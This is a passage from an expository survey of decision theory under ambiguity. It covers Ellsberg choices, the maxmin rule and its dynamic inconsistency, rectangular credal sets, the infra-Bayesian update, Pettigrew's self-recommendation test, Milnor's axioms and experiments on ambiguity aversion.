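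Al-Najjar and Weinstein judge the Ellsberg choices by Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of embarrassment. They compare the choices to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge an event less likely than one of the events it contains, and usually recognise the mistake once it is explained. In their draft *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they add that beliefs ought to change only in response to facts, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent's beliefs either change for other reasons or lead it to interpret evidence in a way it rejects in advance. They attribute the Ellsberg choices to a habit that works well where an opponent may rig the odds, and which people carry over to laboratory urns that nobody can rig. They make no claim in the draft about the unanimity rule or minimax regret.

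The critique appeared in a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*, alongside several responses. Siniscalchi gives the most direct defence in *Two out of three ain't bad*, where he denies that the agent dislikes information. An agent that waits for the announcement gets more information but can no longer settle the later bet in advance. Someone who prefers an even chance of $10 to a certain $2 needn't enjoy risk, since the gamble also pays more on average. Similarly, an agent that bets early may value the information but value commitment more.

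Siniscalchi supports this with a variation in which information is useful. Without the announcement, the agent must choose between a ticket on red-or-yellow, worth at least 1/3, and a ticket on black, worth at least 0. With the announcement, it may choose after learning whether the ball is yellow. If it could commit to taking black on "not yellow" and red-or-yellow on "yellow", it would in effect hold a ticket on black-or-yellow, worth at least 2/3, so the information would be worth 1/3 to it. Without commitment, it would take the red-or-yellow ticket after either announcement and be no better off than if it had heard nothing.

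Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly flush his cigarettes away, because a craving is a physical fact that he can't argue himself out of. They contrast this with a model of an urn, which is a mental construct that anyone can revise if it leads to conflict. Siniscalchi answers that both kinds of preference have a physical basis in the brain, and that theorists should study only preferences that people still hold after reflection. If someone has thought about the conflict and kept both preferences, he argues, calling the result embarrassing only expresses the critic's taste.

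This reply explains why the agent refuses to listen, but it assumes the conflict between the agent and its later self. The agent still pays to restrain that later self, which has the same tastes and knows more. Examples can't show whether people would be ashamed of this, which is an empirical question. The coin-toss experiment doesn't show this either, because the students made a single bet and had no plan to abandon.

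Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that theories of ambiguity aversion haven't shown the Ellsberg choices to be a rational response. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for robust choices, and should not avoid ambiguity for its own sake. He also argues that robust choice by its nature depends on context, and so may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

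### Two games against a bookie

Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals by treating the maxmin agent as a player in a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the credal set. The explanation depends on when the bookie picks. In one game he picks before anyone observes anything, and in the other he picks after the observation.

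In the first game, the bookie must fix the number of black balls in the urn before the draw. If he leaves them all out to ruin a bet on black, he makes yellow as likely as possible, and the agent wins on yellow. In the second game, he can wait for "not yellow" and then leave out the black balls, because the agent can no longer win on yellow. Planning to bet on black is better in the first game, but betting on red is better in the second. An agent that plans according to the first game and later chooses according to the second will contradict itself, although it follows the maxmin rule both times.

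The urn's contents don't change after the draw, so nothing in the urn corresponds to the bookie's second move. That is a reason to prefer the first game here. If an opponent could change the odds after seeing what the agent had learnt, the second game would describe the situation better, and betting on red would be a sensible precaution.

### Restricting the credal set

An agent can avoid the contradiction in several ways, all of which have a price. Siniscalchi's title refers to three things that a theory of ambiguity can't fully combine:

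- complete freedom in the attitudes to ambiguity it allows
- dynamic consistency
- consequentialism, meaning that a choice depends only on the outcomes and uncertainties that remain, and not on what might have happened earlier.

(This condition differs from the axiom of the same name in the reflective-stability theorem.) Dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle combined with his updating rule, so an agent with the Ellsberg preferences has to give up dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both.

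Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep consequentialism and get dynamic consistency by restricting beliefs, an approach that Siniscalchi describes as the most popular in applications. They require the credal set to be rectangular. A set is rectangular for a given announcement if the agent can take the chances of the possible announcements from one distribution in the set, take the chances that follow each announcement from others, and always get a distribution in the set. The worst case for a plan then combines the worst chances for the announcements with the worst case after each one, so planning ahead and choosing later give the same answer.

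The urn's credal set isn't rectangular for the announcement about yellow. The chance of yellow and the chance of black given "not yellow" each range from 0 to 2/3, but not every pair of values is possible. For example, if there are no black balls, the chance of yellow must be 2/3. The smallest rectangular set containing the original includes every pair, even 0 for both, which would mean that every ball was red. With this larger set, black-or-yellow is worth at least 0 and red-or-yellow at least 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on red and sticks to its plan.

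The agent is now consistent, but it has lost the information that a third of the balls are red, because its new set lets the chance of red be anything from 1/9 to 1. Choosing the rectangular set more carefully doesn't help. The chance of red is the chance of "not yellow" times the chance of red given "not yellow". If this product must equal 1/3 for every combination of the two, neither can vary, and the set has only one member. So for this announcement, an agent with a rectangular set can't both know the chance of red and be unsure of the chance of yellow.

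How much the restriction to rectangular sets matters depends largely on what the agent expects to learn. If the agent will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, since the chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow. The restriction also does little harm where separate features of the world vary independently, as in robust Markov decision processes. An agent that doesn't know which question will be answered can't count on the restriction being this harmless.

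### Updating that depends on the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original credal set and give up consequentialism. Under their rules, the agent updates only some of the distributions, selected so that its original plan is still optimal afterwards. In the sunk-cost example, Siniscalchi works through the rule that preserves as much ambiguity as possible. An agent that has paid the $30 fee updates only the distributions in which the chance of black was between 1/6 and 2/3. After "not yellow", the chances of black and red both range from 1/3 to 2/3. The two bets are then equally good, so the agent is willing to bet on black as planned.

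If the fee isn't worth paying, the plan is to bet on red, and the agent updates every distribution. It hears the same announcement about the same urn and concludes that black may have no chance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of beliefs that a rational agent would have no independent reason to make. Siniscalchi replies that giving up consequentialism means accepting this dependence on the decision problem, so it isn't a further objection. But he shares some of their misgivings, and is troubled that an agent can receive the same information in two decision problems and see different amounts of ambiguity in it.

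### Carrying excluded branches forward

Infra-Bayesianism also gives up consequentialism, but leaves the set of distributions intact. It attaches a constant, or offset, to each distribution, as Aryal and colleagues describe. When the agent makes an observation, it removes the possibilities that the observation excludes. It then adds to the offset the expected utility that its policy would have obtained in them. If μ is a distribution with offset c, the observation is L and the utility of the policy's outcome is g, the update is

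μ → μ restricted to L, and c → c + (the part of E_μ[g] that comes from outside L).

For each restricted distribution in the set, the agent adds the offset to a choice's expected utility over what remains, and it values the choice at the lowest total. It doesn't rescale each distribution separately, as Bayes' rule would. The urn calculation needs only the two ends of the range, because the rule is linear and creates no new corners. All offsets start at zero, and yellow would have paid 1 under either bet.

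| Distribution | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset from yellow | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The lowest values are the same as before the draw, so the agent bets on black as planned. They can't change, because for each distribution the remaining expected utility and the offset add up to the expected utility of the original plan.

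The last step, normalisation, shifts and rescales all the values together so that a utility of 0 on everything that remains has value 0 and a utility of 1 has value 1. This is already true here, so the step changes nothing, and in general it can't reverse a preference. With only one distribution, the offset is the same for every remaining choice, so the agent can ignore it and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

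The drawback appears when yellow pays nothing, so that the offsets are 0. Suppose the agent holds a ticket on red and hears that the ball isn't yellow. For one cent, it can swap the ticket for one on red-or-black, which is now certain to win. The ticket on red is worth 1/3 under both distributions. The certain winner is worth 1/3 if there are no black balls and 1 if there are no yellow ones. Its lowest value is therefore also 1/3, so the agent won't pay the cent. An agent that updated each distribution separately would pay up to $66.

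The refusal matches the agent's original ranking, since before the draw the agent also saw no gain in a plan to swap. In the worst case for that plan, the urn held no black balls and the swap would have been pointless. But the agent still guards against an urn with 60 yellow balls after learning that the ball is not yellow.

| Approach | Allows both Ellsberg preferences in this urn | Keeps to its plan after the announcement | Ignores what yellow would have paid |
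| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility with Bayes' rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maxmin, updating each distribution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maxmin, rectangular set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maxmin, Hanany and Klibanoff's rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maxmin, infra-Bayesian rule | Yes | Yes | No |

An expected utility maximiser cannot have the Ellsberg preferences, so it cannot act on the difference between a known chance and an unknown one. A maxmin agent can have those preferences only if it either fails to keep to its plans or takes into account what might have happened. For an agent that deals with predictors, the last of these is the smallest sacrifice, because even an expected utility maximiser must take into account what might have happened if it is to pay in counterfactual mugging.

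### Applying a rule to the choice of rule

Even an agent that keeps to its plans might wish it had a different rule. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) proposes testing for this by applying a decision theory to the choice between decision theories. He calls the theory self-recommending if it permits its own use and self-undermining if it doesn't.

Pettigrew thinks that money pumps and similar arguments prove little by themselves. Each describes a sequence of choices in which a rule does badly, but the rule may do well enough elsewhere to make up for it. Weighing its failures against its successes itself requires a decision theory, and using a rival theory would beg the question, so he uses the theory being assessed. He also argues that a correct theory could hardly forbid people to use it. The obvious exception is a theory that is too hard to compute, which he sets aside by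 assuming that anyone who adopts a theory will always pick an option it permits.

This requirement is weaker than reflective stability, because a theory meets it as long as it ranks no alternative above itself. The requirement also applies to agents with credal sets, whom the reflective-stability theorem did not cover.

In the basic version, the agent will face a choice between two options whose utilities depend on which of two states is true. All four utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has a uniform distribution over them. It must choose its rule before it learns the utilities.

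An expected-utility maximiser approves of its own rule whatever its probabilities, because a rule that does best by those probabilities in every decision problem also does best by them on average. Pettigrew proves this only for Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the states don't depend on the choice, and leaves open whether it holds for the causal and evidential versions.

For many credal sets, a maxmin agent would not approve of its own rule. Pettigrew lets the chance of state 1 run from 0 to q and compares the maxmin rule with one that maximises expected utility at the midpoint, q/2. Across the range of q, the midpoint rule has the higher minimum expected utility, so a maxmin agent would prefer to use it. The same happens when the chance runs from 0.1 to 0.3, in an example with three states and in another with three options. These calculations cover particular sets and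 don't prove that the maxmin rule always fails in this way.

When the chance may be anything from 0 to 1, the expected utilities can be calculated exactly. The maxmin agent takes the option whose worse outcome is higher, and its expected utility is 0.6. The midpoint rule takes the option with the higher average, and its expected utility is about 0.617. Each figure is the same under every distribution in the credal set, because random utilities make the two states interchangeable. So before the agent knows which problem it will face, its choice of rule involves no ambiguity.

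The maxmin agent has found a hedge, like the maxmin leader who had to appoint a successor for the two $4 offers. A cautious choice guards against state 1 in some problems and against state 2 in others, so over many random problems the agent gives up utility for protection it doesn't need. With these random utilities, the rule a maxmin agent would like best is to maximise expected utility, using whichever chance in its credal set is closest to 1/2. If the range is 0.1 to 0.3, it would use 0.3.

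The hedge requires known odds of facing each problem. If the agent already knows which problem it will face, the maxmin rule picks the option with the highest minimum, and no rule that simply picks one of the two options can do better. Pettigrew also considers agents with no probabilities for anything, including which problem they will face. For them, the rule that maximises utility in the worst state and the Hurwicz rule both recommend themselves. But passing is easy here, because the worst case is a problem in which both options are worth 0, and every theory gets 0 there. Pettigrew notes that permissive rules pass more easily, and shows that a stricter version, which also rejects any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, still passes. The negative result concerns agents with a credal set over states and a precise distribution over problems. It leaves open what happens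 when the agent is also unsure how likely each problem is.

Pettigrew uses the same method to find credal sets for which maximality also undermines itself. The test also counts against several versions of risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's theory for agents who know the probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes.

A defender of the maxmin rule can answer that the test assumes the agent applies the rule afresh to each problem as it comes. An agent could instead apply the rule once, to its whole policy. In Pettigrew's setting, it would adopt the policy with the highest minimum, which is to maximise expected utility with the chance closest to 1/2. The infra-Bayesian update would keep it to that policy when a problem arrived, so it would approve of its own rule. However, it would have to give up the idea that every choice should show caution, and an observer in this setting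 would take it for an expected utility maximiser.

Passing the test is no evidence that an expected-utility agent's probabilities deserve trust. Pettigrew's theorem holds for any probabilities, so an agent that is nearly certain of state 1 for no good reason will still recommend maximising expected utility with those probabilities. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) similarly concede to the people they criticise that the Bayesian method doesn't settle what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

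## Whether anything singles out the worst case as the rule for ambiguity

An agent that can keep to its plans still needs a reason to rank them by their lowest expected utility. Accepting credal sets isn't a sufficient reason, because several other rules use the same sets. Defenders of this ranking have looked for a reason in axioms and, more recently, in what an agent can learn. Experiments with people who had a chance to reconsider their choices also bear on the question.

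### Four rules on one table

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads may be anything from 0 to 1, and an agent must take one of four options.

| Option | Utility on heads | Utility on tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Largest regret | Has the highest expected utility when the chance of heads is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4/9 or more |
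| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | Never |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Never |
| D | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 4/9 or less |

The maxmin agent takes B, and the minimax-regret agent takes C. A Hurwicz agent that gives equal weight to the lowest and highest expected utility takes A. It would take C if the weight on the lowest, α, were between 2/3 and 3/4, and B if α were above 3/4.

A fourth rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Troffaes credits the idea to I. J. Good and Isaac Levi. Here the rule permits A and D but excludes B and C because, whatever the chance of heads, either A or D is worth at least 4.44. The maxmin agent can reply that this doesn't help someone who has no idea which of the two is worth that much.

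The reply no longer works if the agent can randomise and abide by the result. Taking A with chance 4/9 and D otherwise has an expected value of 4.44 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the maxmin agent prefers this mixture to B. The minimax-regret agent also mixes A and D, but takes A with chance 5/9. The Hurwicz agent with equal weights still takes A every time. All three choices are now E-admissible, since A and D are equally good when the chance of heads is exactly 4/9, so E-admissibility can't settle the rules' remaining disagreement about how often to take A.

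Another advantage of E-admissibility, Troffaes points out, is that its shortlist never grows when the credal set shrinks. If the agent learns that the chance of heads is at least 1/2, only A remains. The maxmin agent usually picks one option even in complete ignorance, and may have to abandon it after learning more. Without randomisation, it would switch from B to A on learning the same fact. But an agent that has learned nothing must still choose between A and D, and a theory meant to guide choice would have to supplement E-admissibility to settle which.

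### Milnor's axioms

In *Games Against Nature* (1951; published version 1954), John Milnor studied which axioms each decision rule satisfies. He assumed complete ignorance, in which the agent knows the utility of each option in each state but nothing about which state is true. This corresponds to a credal set containing every distribution.

The comparison covers the maxmin rule, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret and the Laplace rule, which gives every state the same probability and maximises expected utility. All four rank every option on the menu, do not depend on how the states are labelled, and rank one option above another if it is better in every state. They differ on the following axioms.

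| Axiom | What it requires | Laplace | Maxmin | Hurwicz (α below 1) | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option to the menu doesn't change how the others rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Adding the same utility to every option in one state doesn't change the ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two states with the same utilities doesn't change the ranking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
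| Convexity | An even mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The coin example shows most of these failures. The Laplace rule ranks A above D, by 5 to 4. If we split tails into "tails, with the coin facing north" and "tails, with the coin facing south", A is worth 3.33 and D is worth 5.33, so the ranking reverses although the bets are the same. Minimax regret selects C from the full menu. If we remove D, which the rule would never select, the largest regrets of A, B and C become 3, 7 and 4, and the rule selects A instead.

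An agent using the maxmin rule prefers B to A. If every option paid 5 more on tails, A would guarantee 5 and B only 3, so the agent would prefer A. A three-state example shows that the Hurwicz rule violates convexity. A bet that pays 1 in the first state and a bet that pays 1 in the second both score 1 − α. An even mixture of the two pays 1/2 in each of those states and nothing in the third, so it scores half as much.

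The Ellsberg preferences reverse when both bets gain the same prize on yellow, which violates column linearity. Minimax regret satisfies column linearity, so it cannot produce these preferences with any credal set. Among these rules, only the maxmin and Hurwicz rules can.

No new rule could satisfy the whole list either. Let (1, 0) be an option with utility 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. By symmetry, it is as good as (0, 1). Splitting the second state makes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) equally good. By symmetry again, (1, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 0). Row adjunction lets us combine these comparisons, so (0, 1, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 1). Subtracting 1 from every option's utility in the second state then makes (0, 0, 0) as good as (0, 0, 1). By the same argument for the other two states, (0, 0, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 1), even though (1, 1, 1) is better in every state.

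Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a similar result without column linearity. He requires instead that an agent prefer any option that is never worse than another and better in at least one state. By symmetry, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good. Splitting a state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), so these are equally good too. By symmetry again, (1, 2, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 1), so (2, 1, 1) must also be as good as (2, 2, 1). This violates the requirement, because (2, 2, 1) is better in the middle state and no worse elsewhere.

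Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend the Laplace rule. Critics of the rule complain that its verdicts depend on an arbitrary division into states, but he argues that every plausible rule has this defect. The maxmin rule avoids it only by ignoring improvements outside the worst case. If dominance breaks ties, the agent prefers (2, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 1), but it still finds both as good as (1, 2, 2), so its indifference is intransitive. The leximin rule instead breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on, but its verdicts depend on the division into states, as the Laplace rule's do.

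### What the minimum has in its favour

Column duplication can seem harmless or absurd, depending on what the agent knows about the states. Suppose one ticket wins in 99 of 100 states and another wins only in the remaining state. The maxmin, Hurwicz and minimax-regret rules all treat the tickets as equally good, because merging the 99 states leaves each ticket with one winning state. If the agent knows nothing about the states, the number in which a ticket wins is no evidence of how likely it is to win. If the states are the balls in an urn, the agent usually does know something about them, and the credal set should exclude most distributions.

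An agent that accepts column duplication and row adjunction, along with the basic axioms and continuity, must judge each option only by its lowest and highest utility, as the Hurwicz rule does. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Leonid Hurwicz characterised his rule before Milnor's paper appeared, using axioms he credited to Herman Chernoff.

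Convexity then implies that only an option's lowest utility matters. The options (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equally good, so their even mixture, (1/2, 1/2, 0), must be at least as good as either. It can't be better, because its highest utility is lower and its lowest is the same. An option with a lowest utility of 0 and a highest of 1 is therefore as good as one with a lowest of 0 and a highest of 1/2. We can repeat the argument to halve the highest utility as often as we like, so the highest utility cannot matter.

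Among rules that depend only on the best and worst cases, the maxmin rule is the only one under which an agent never objects to a hedge. This is the clearest sense in which an axiom singles out the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion singles it out in a similar way for smaller credal sets. But someone who likes the Hurwicz rule can reject the axiom on the grounds that giving up a chance of the best outcome is a good reason to object to a hedge.

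Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, address a different objection, that the maxmin rule concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low. A farmer who uses the rule and considers a state in which war destroys every crop would be indifferent between all crops. Puppe and Schlag let each state have its own set of possible payoffs, and find that Milnor's axioms still characterise the maxmin rule as long as those sets overlap. The farmer's sets do not overlap if the best harvest in wartime is worse than the worst harvest in peacetime.

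Minimax regret also satisfies convexity, so a preference for hedging doesn't count against it. Its weakness is that its choices depend on the menu, but some economists treat this dependence as informative. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, compares several axiom systems for the rule and identifies ambiguity with failures of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle close to row adjunction. On this approach, an observer would detect that the agent regards the coin as ambiguous from the switch from C to A when D is removed, since an expected utility maximiser would never make that switch.

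In return, minimax regret keeps a version of the full independence axiom. If we mix every option on the menu with the same act, in the same proportion, the differences between options shrink by the same factor, and so do the regrets. A regret-minimising agent's choice therefore stays the same. A maxmin agent's choice may change, because the added act may hedge one option and not another. The choice between these two rules thus depends on whether a rational agent may care about options it rejects or about prizes that every option shares. The Ellsberg choices favour maxmin only for someone who already regards them as reasonable.

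### Whether an agent can learn under the rule

In a comment on an online forum, Kosoy proposes that a decision rule should allow an agent to learn natural classes of hypotheses. This test doesn't appear in this axiomatic tradition, and the comment gives no proofs of the results it claims.

In this test, a rule D is a continuous function from credal sets to numbers. A law, as in infra-Bayesianism, assigns each policy a credal set over histories. A time step n is chosen at random, with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ for some γ between 0 and 1, and the next k actions and observations form a record. Each policy then has a credal set over records, and the agent scores the policy by applying D to that set. If D gives the lowest expected reward of a record across the set, this is the maxmin rule. As γ approaches 1, the sampled step tends to come later, so early mistakes count for less.

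A class of laws is learnable under D if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, such that for every law in the class

(the highest score of any policy under that law) − (the score of the family's policy) → 0 as γ → 1.

The family's policy can't depend on which law is true, so it has to find out from experience.

The maxmin rule passes for a large class of environments with finitely many states, provided, roughly, that no mistake is permanent. This condition holds, for example, if the agent can always force a return to the starting state. Kosoy claims that Hurwicz mixtures of the lowest and highest expected reward also pass under the same conditions, for any value of α. She also thinks that a rule passes if enlarging the credal set never lowers the score the rule assigns. Such rules are uninteresting, because the agent can assume that the ambiguity will be resolved in its favour.

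Some similar-looking rules fail in general, including those that add the minimum expected values of two different rewards. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. One reward is 1 on heads and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 on tails and 0 otherwise. The agent always receives a total of 1, but each reward has a minimum of 0, so the minima add up to 0. The two worst cases occur in different worlds, and the agent gets evidence from only one of them. That may be why learning fails under such rules, though the comment doesn't explain the failure. Adding a minimum to a rule of the uninteresting kind also fails in general, but Hurwicz mixtures are an exception, and in those both parts use the same reward.

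The open problem is whether any learnable rule exists besides the Hurwicz mixtures and the rules that never penalise a larger credal set. Finding one would give new versions of infra-Bayesianism, while Kosoy says that proving there are none would be a novel justification of the maxmin rule. That justification would be only partial, because every Hurwicz mixture is also learnable, so learnability can't explain why α should be 1 rather than 1/2. Convexity could explain it, but convexity is an axiom about hedging, not learning.

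The regret bounds Kosoy has proved with Appel and with Pathak use the minimum throughout, so they don't confirm the claims about other rules. The test also leaves out rules such as minimax regret and E-admissibility, which compare a policy with its alternatives, because D takes only one policy's credal set at a time.

### Whether people stand by their choices

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's embarrassment test, whether a choice is rational depends partly on whether people still want to make it after they have understood the case against it. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, subjects made choices, read arguments for choosing the other way, and then chose again. One task was a version of the economist Maurice Allais's problem, in which many people violate the sure-thing principle even though all the probabilities are known. Violating the principle was still the most common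 pattern after subjects had read the arguments.

Savage, by contrast, violated his own theory when he first met Allais's problem, then convinced himself that he had made a mistake. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine the structure of his reasoning and defend it against the philosopher John Broome's criticism of arguments that assume people can reason their way to rationality. If Savage was right to change his mind and Slovic and Tversky's subjects understood what they read, the test gives different results for the same choices.

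Allais's problem does not favour the maxmin rule over expected utility, because the two rules coincide when the probabilities are known. In a related experiment, *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* finds that violations did not become less common when subjects could reduce the ambiguity by learning from data. Theories that become expected utility once the ambiguity is gone would predict a decline, so the result raises doubts about how much of the violation comes from ambiguity.

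In 2007, Yoram Halevy ran an experiment on compound lotteries, whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Suppose someone fills an urn with 100 red and blue balls by picking one of the 101 possible mixtures, each with the same chance. The chance of drawing red is 1/2, so a person who works it out should value a bet on this urn as much as a bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) reports Halevy's finding that many people's choices don't fit this calculation, and that dislike of compound lotteries is closely associated with dislike of ambiguity. When Gillen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 and corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the two dislikes was close to 1.

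If people dislike compound lotteries because they get the arithmetic wrong, the correlation suggests that they may make the Ellsberg choices for the same reason. But people may dislike any bet whose odds they have to work out, and still dislike it once someone has told them the odds. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

Jabarian and Lazarus designed a bet on which ambiguity can only help. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back and draws again, and the bet wins if the colours match. If the share of red balls is p, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)². This is 1/2 when p is 1/2, 5/9 when p is 1/3, and never less than 1/2. The bet on an urn of unknown mixture is therefore at least as good as a bet with a known even chance. A maxmin agent that allows every p would be indifferent between the two bets, and a Hurwicz agent with α below 1 would prefer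 the unknown urn, so neither would pay to avoid it.

The experimenters recruited 880 people online, matched to the US population by age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed checks on attention and consistency. Each bet had a $3 prize, and participants said which sure amounts they would prefer to it, answering twice for most bets. On average, they valued a single draw from the known urn at 118 cents and the double draw from the unknown urn at 101 cents. When each person's two answers were averaged, 54.9% of participants gave the known urn the higher value. Careless answers alone would put many people on each side, so the 17-cent gap is better evidence than the percentage.

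One treatment tested whether its 179 participants understood the bet. They also valued the double draw from urns with limits on the unknown mixture.

| Red balls out of 100 | Average value of the double draw |
| --- | --- |
| Between 40 and 60 | 98.6 cents |
| Between 60 and 100 | 132.2 cents |
| Between 95 and 100 | 207.7 cents |

These people evidently saw that a lopsided urn makes a match more likely, yet they were no less averse to the fully unknown urn than participants in the other treatments (p = 0.63). Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that misunderstanding does not explain most of the aversion, and that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake. But only half of the 179 saw the limited urns before valuing the main bet, which weakens the comparison. Given the reported standard error, the data are compatible with a reduction in aversion of up to about 11 cents among that half.

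People may also have misunderstood the bet and thought that the mixture could change between the two draws. If the share of red were 1/4 for the first draw and 3/4 for the second, the chance of a match would be only 3/8, and an ordinary maxmin agent would avoid the bet. To check this, Jabarian and Lazarus offered 192 people a bet on two balls from two separate unknown urns. Participants valued the double draw from one urn at only 1.7 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance, so the test could not rule out the misunderstanding. The urns with limits don't rule it out either, since a match is likely whenever both draws come from mostly red urns.

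Another group of 158 people also valued bets on the urn with a randomly chosen mixture. The correlation between avoiding that urn and avoiding the double draw was 0.95 after correction for measurement error. This fits Halevy's finding and again leaves open whether people dislike ambiguity or complexity.

No participant in the two-ball experiment read an explanation of why the unknown urn is at least as good and then got a chance to reconsider. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they seem to understand part of a problem, but the embarrassment test depends on what they would do after understanding all of it. Slovic and Tversky's design comes closer, but participants may keep their choice out of conviction or because they didn't understand the argument, and may change it out of deference to the experimenter. Those who think a choice can be wrong whatever the chooser believes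 would not accept a majority either way as proof.

Even if everyone stood by the Ellsberg choices after full reflection, that would support departing from expected utility but not adopting the minimum rule in particular, because a sufficiently cautious Hurwicz agent makes the same choices.
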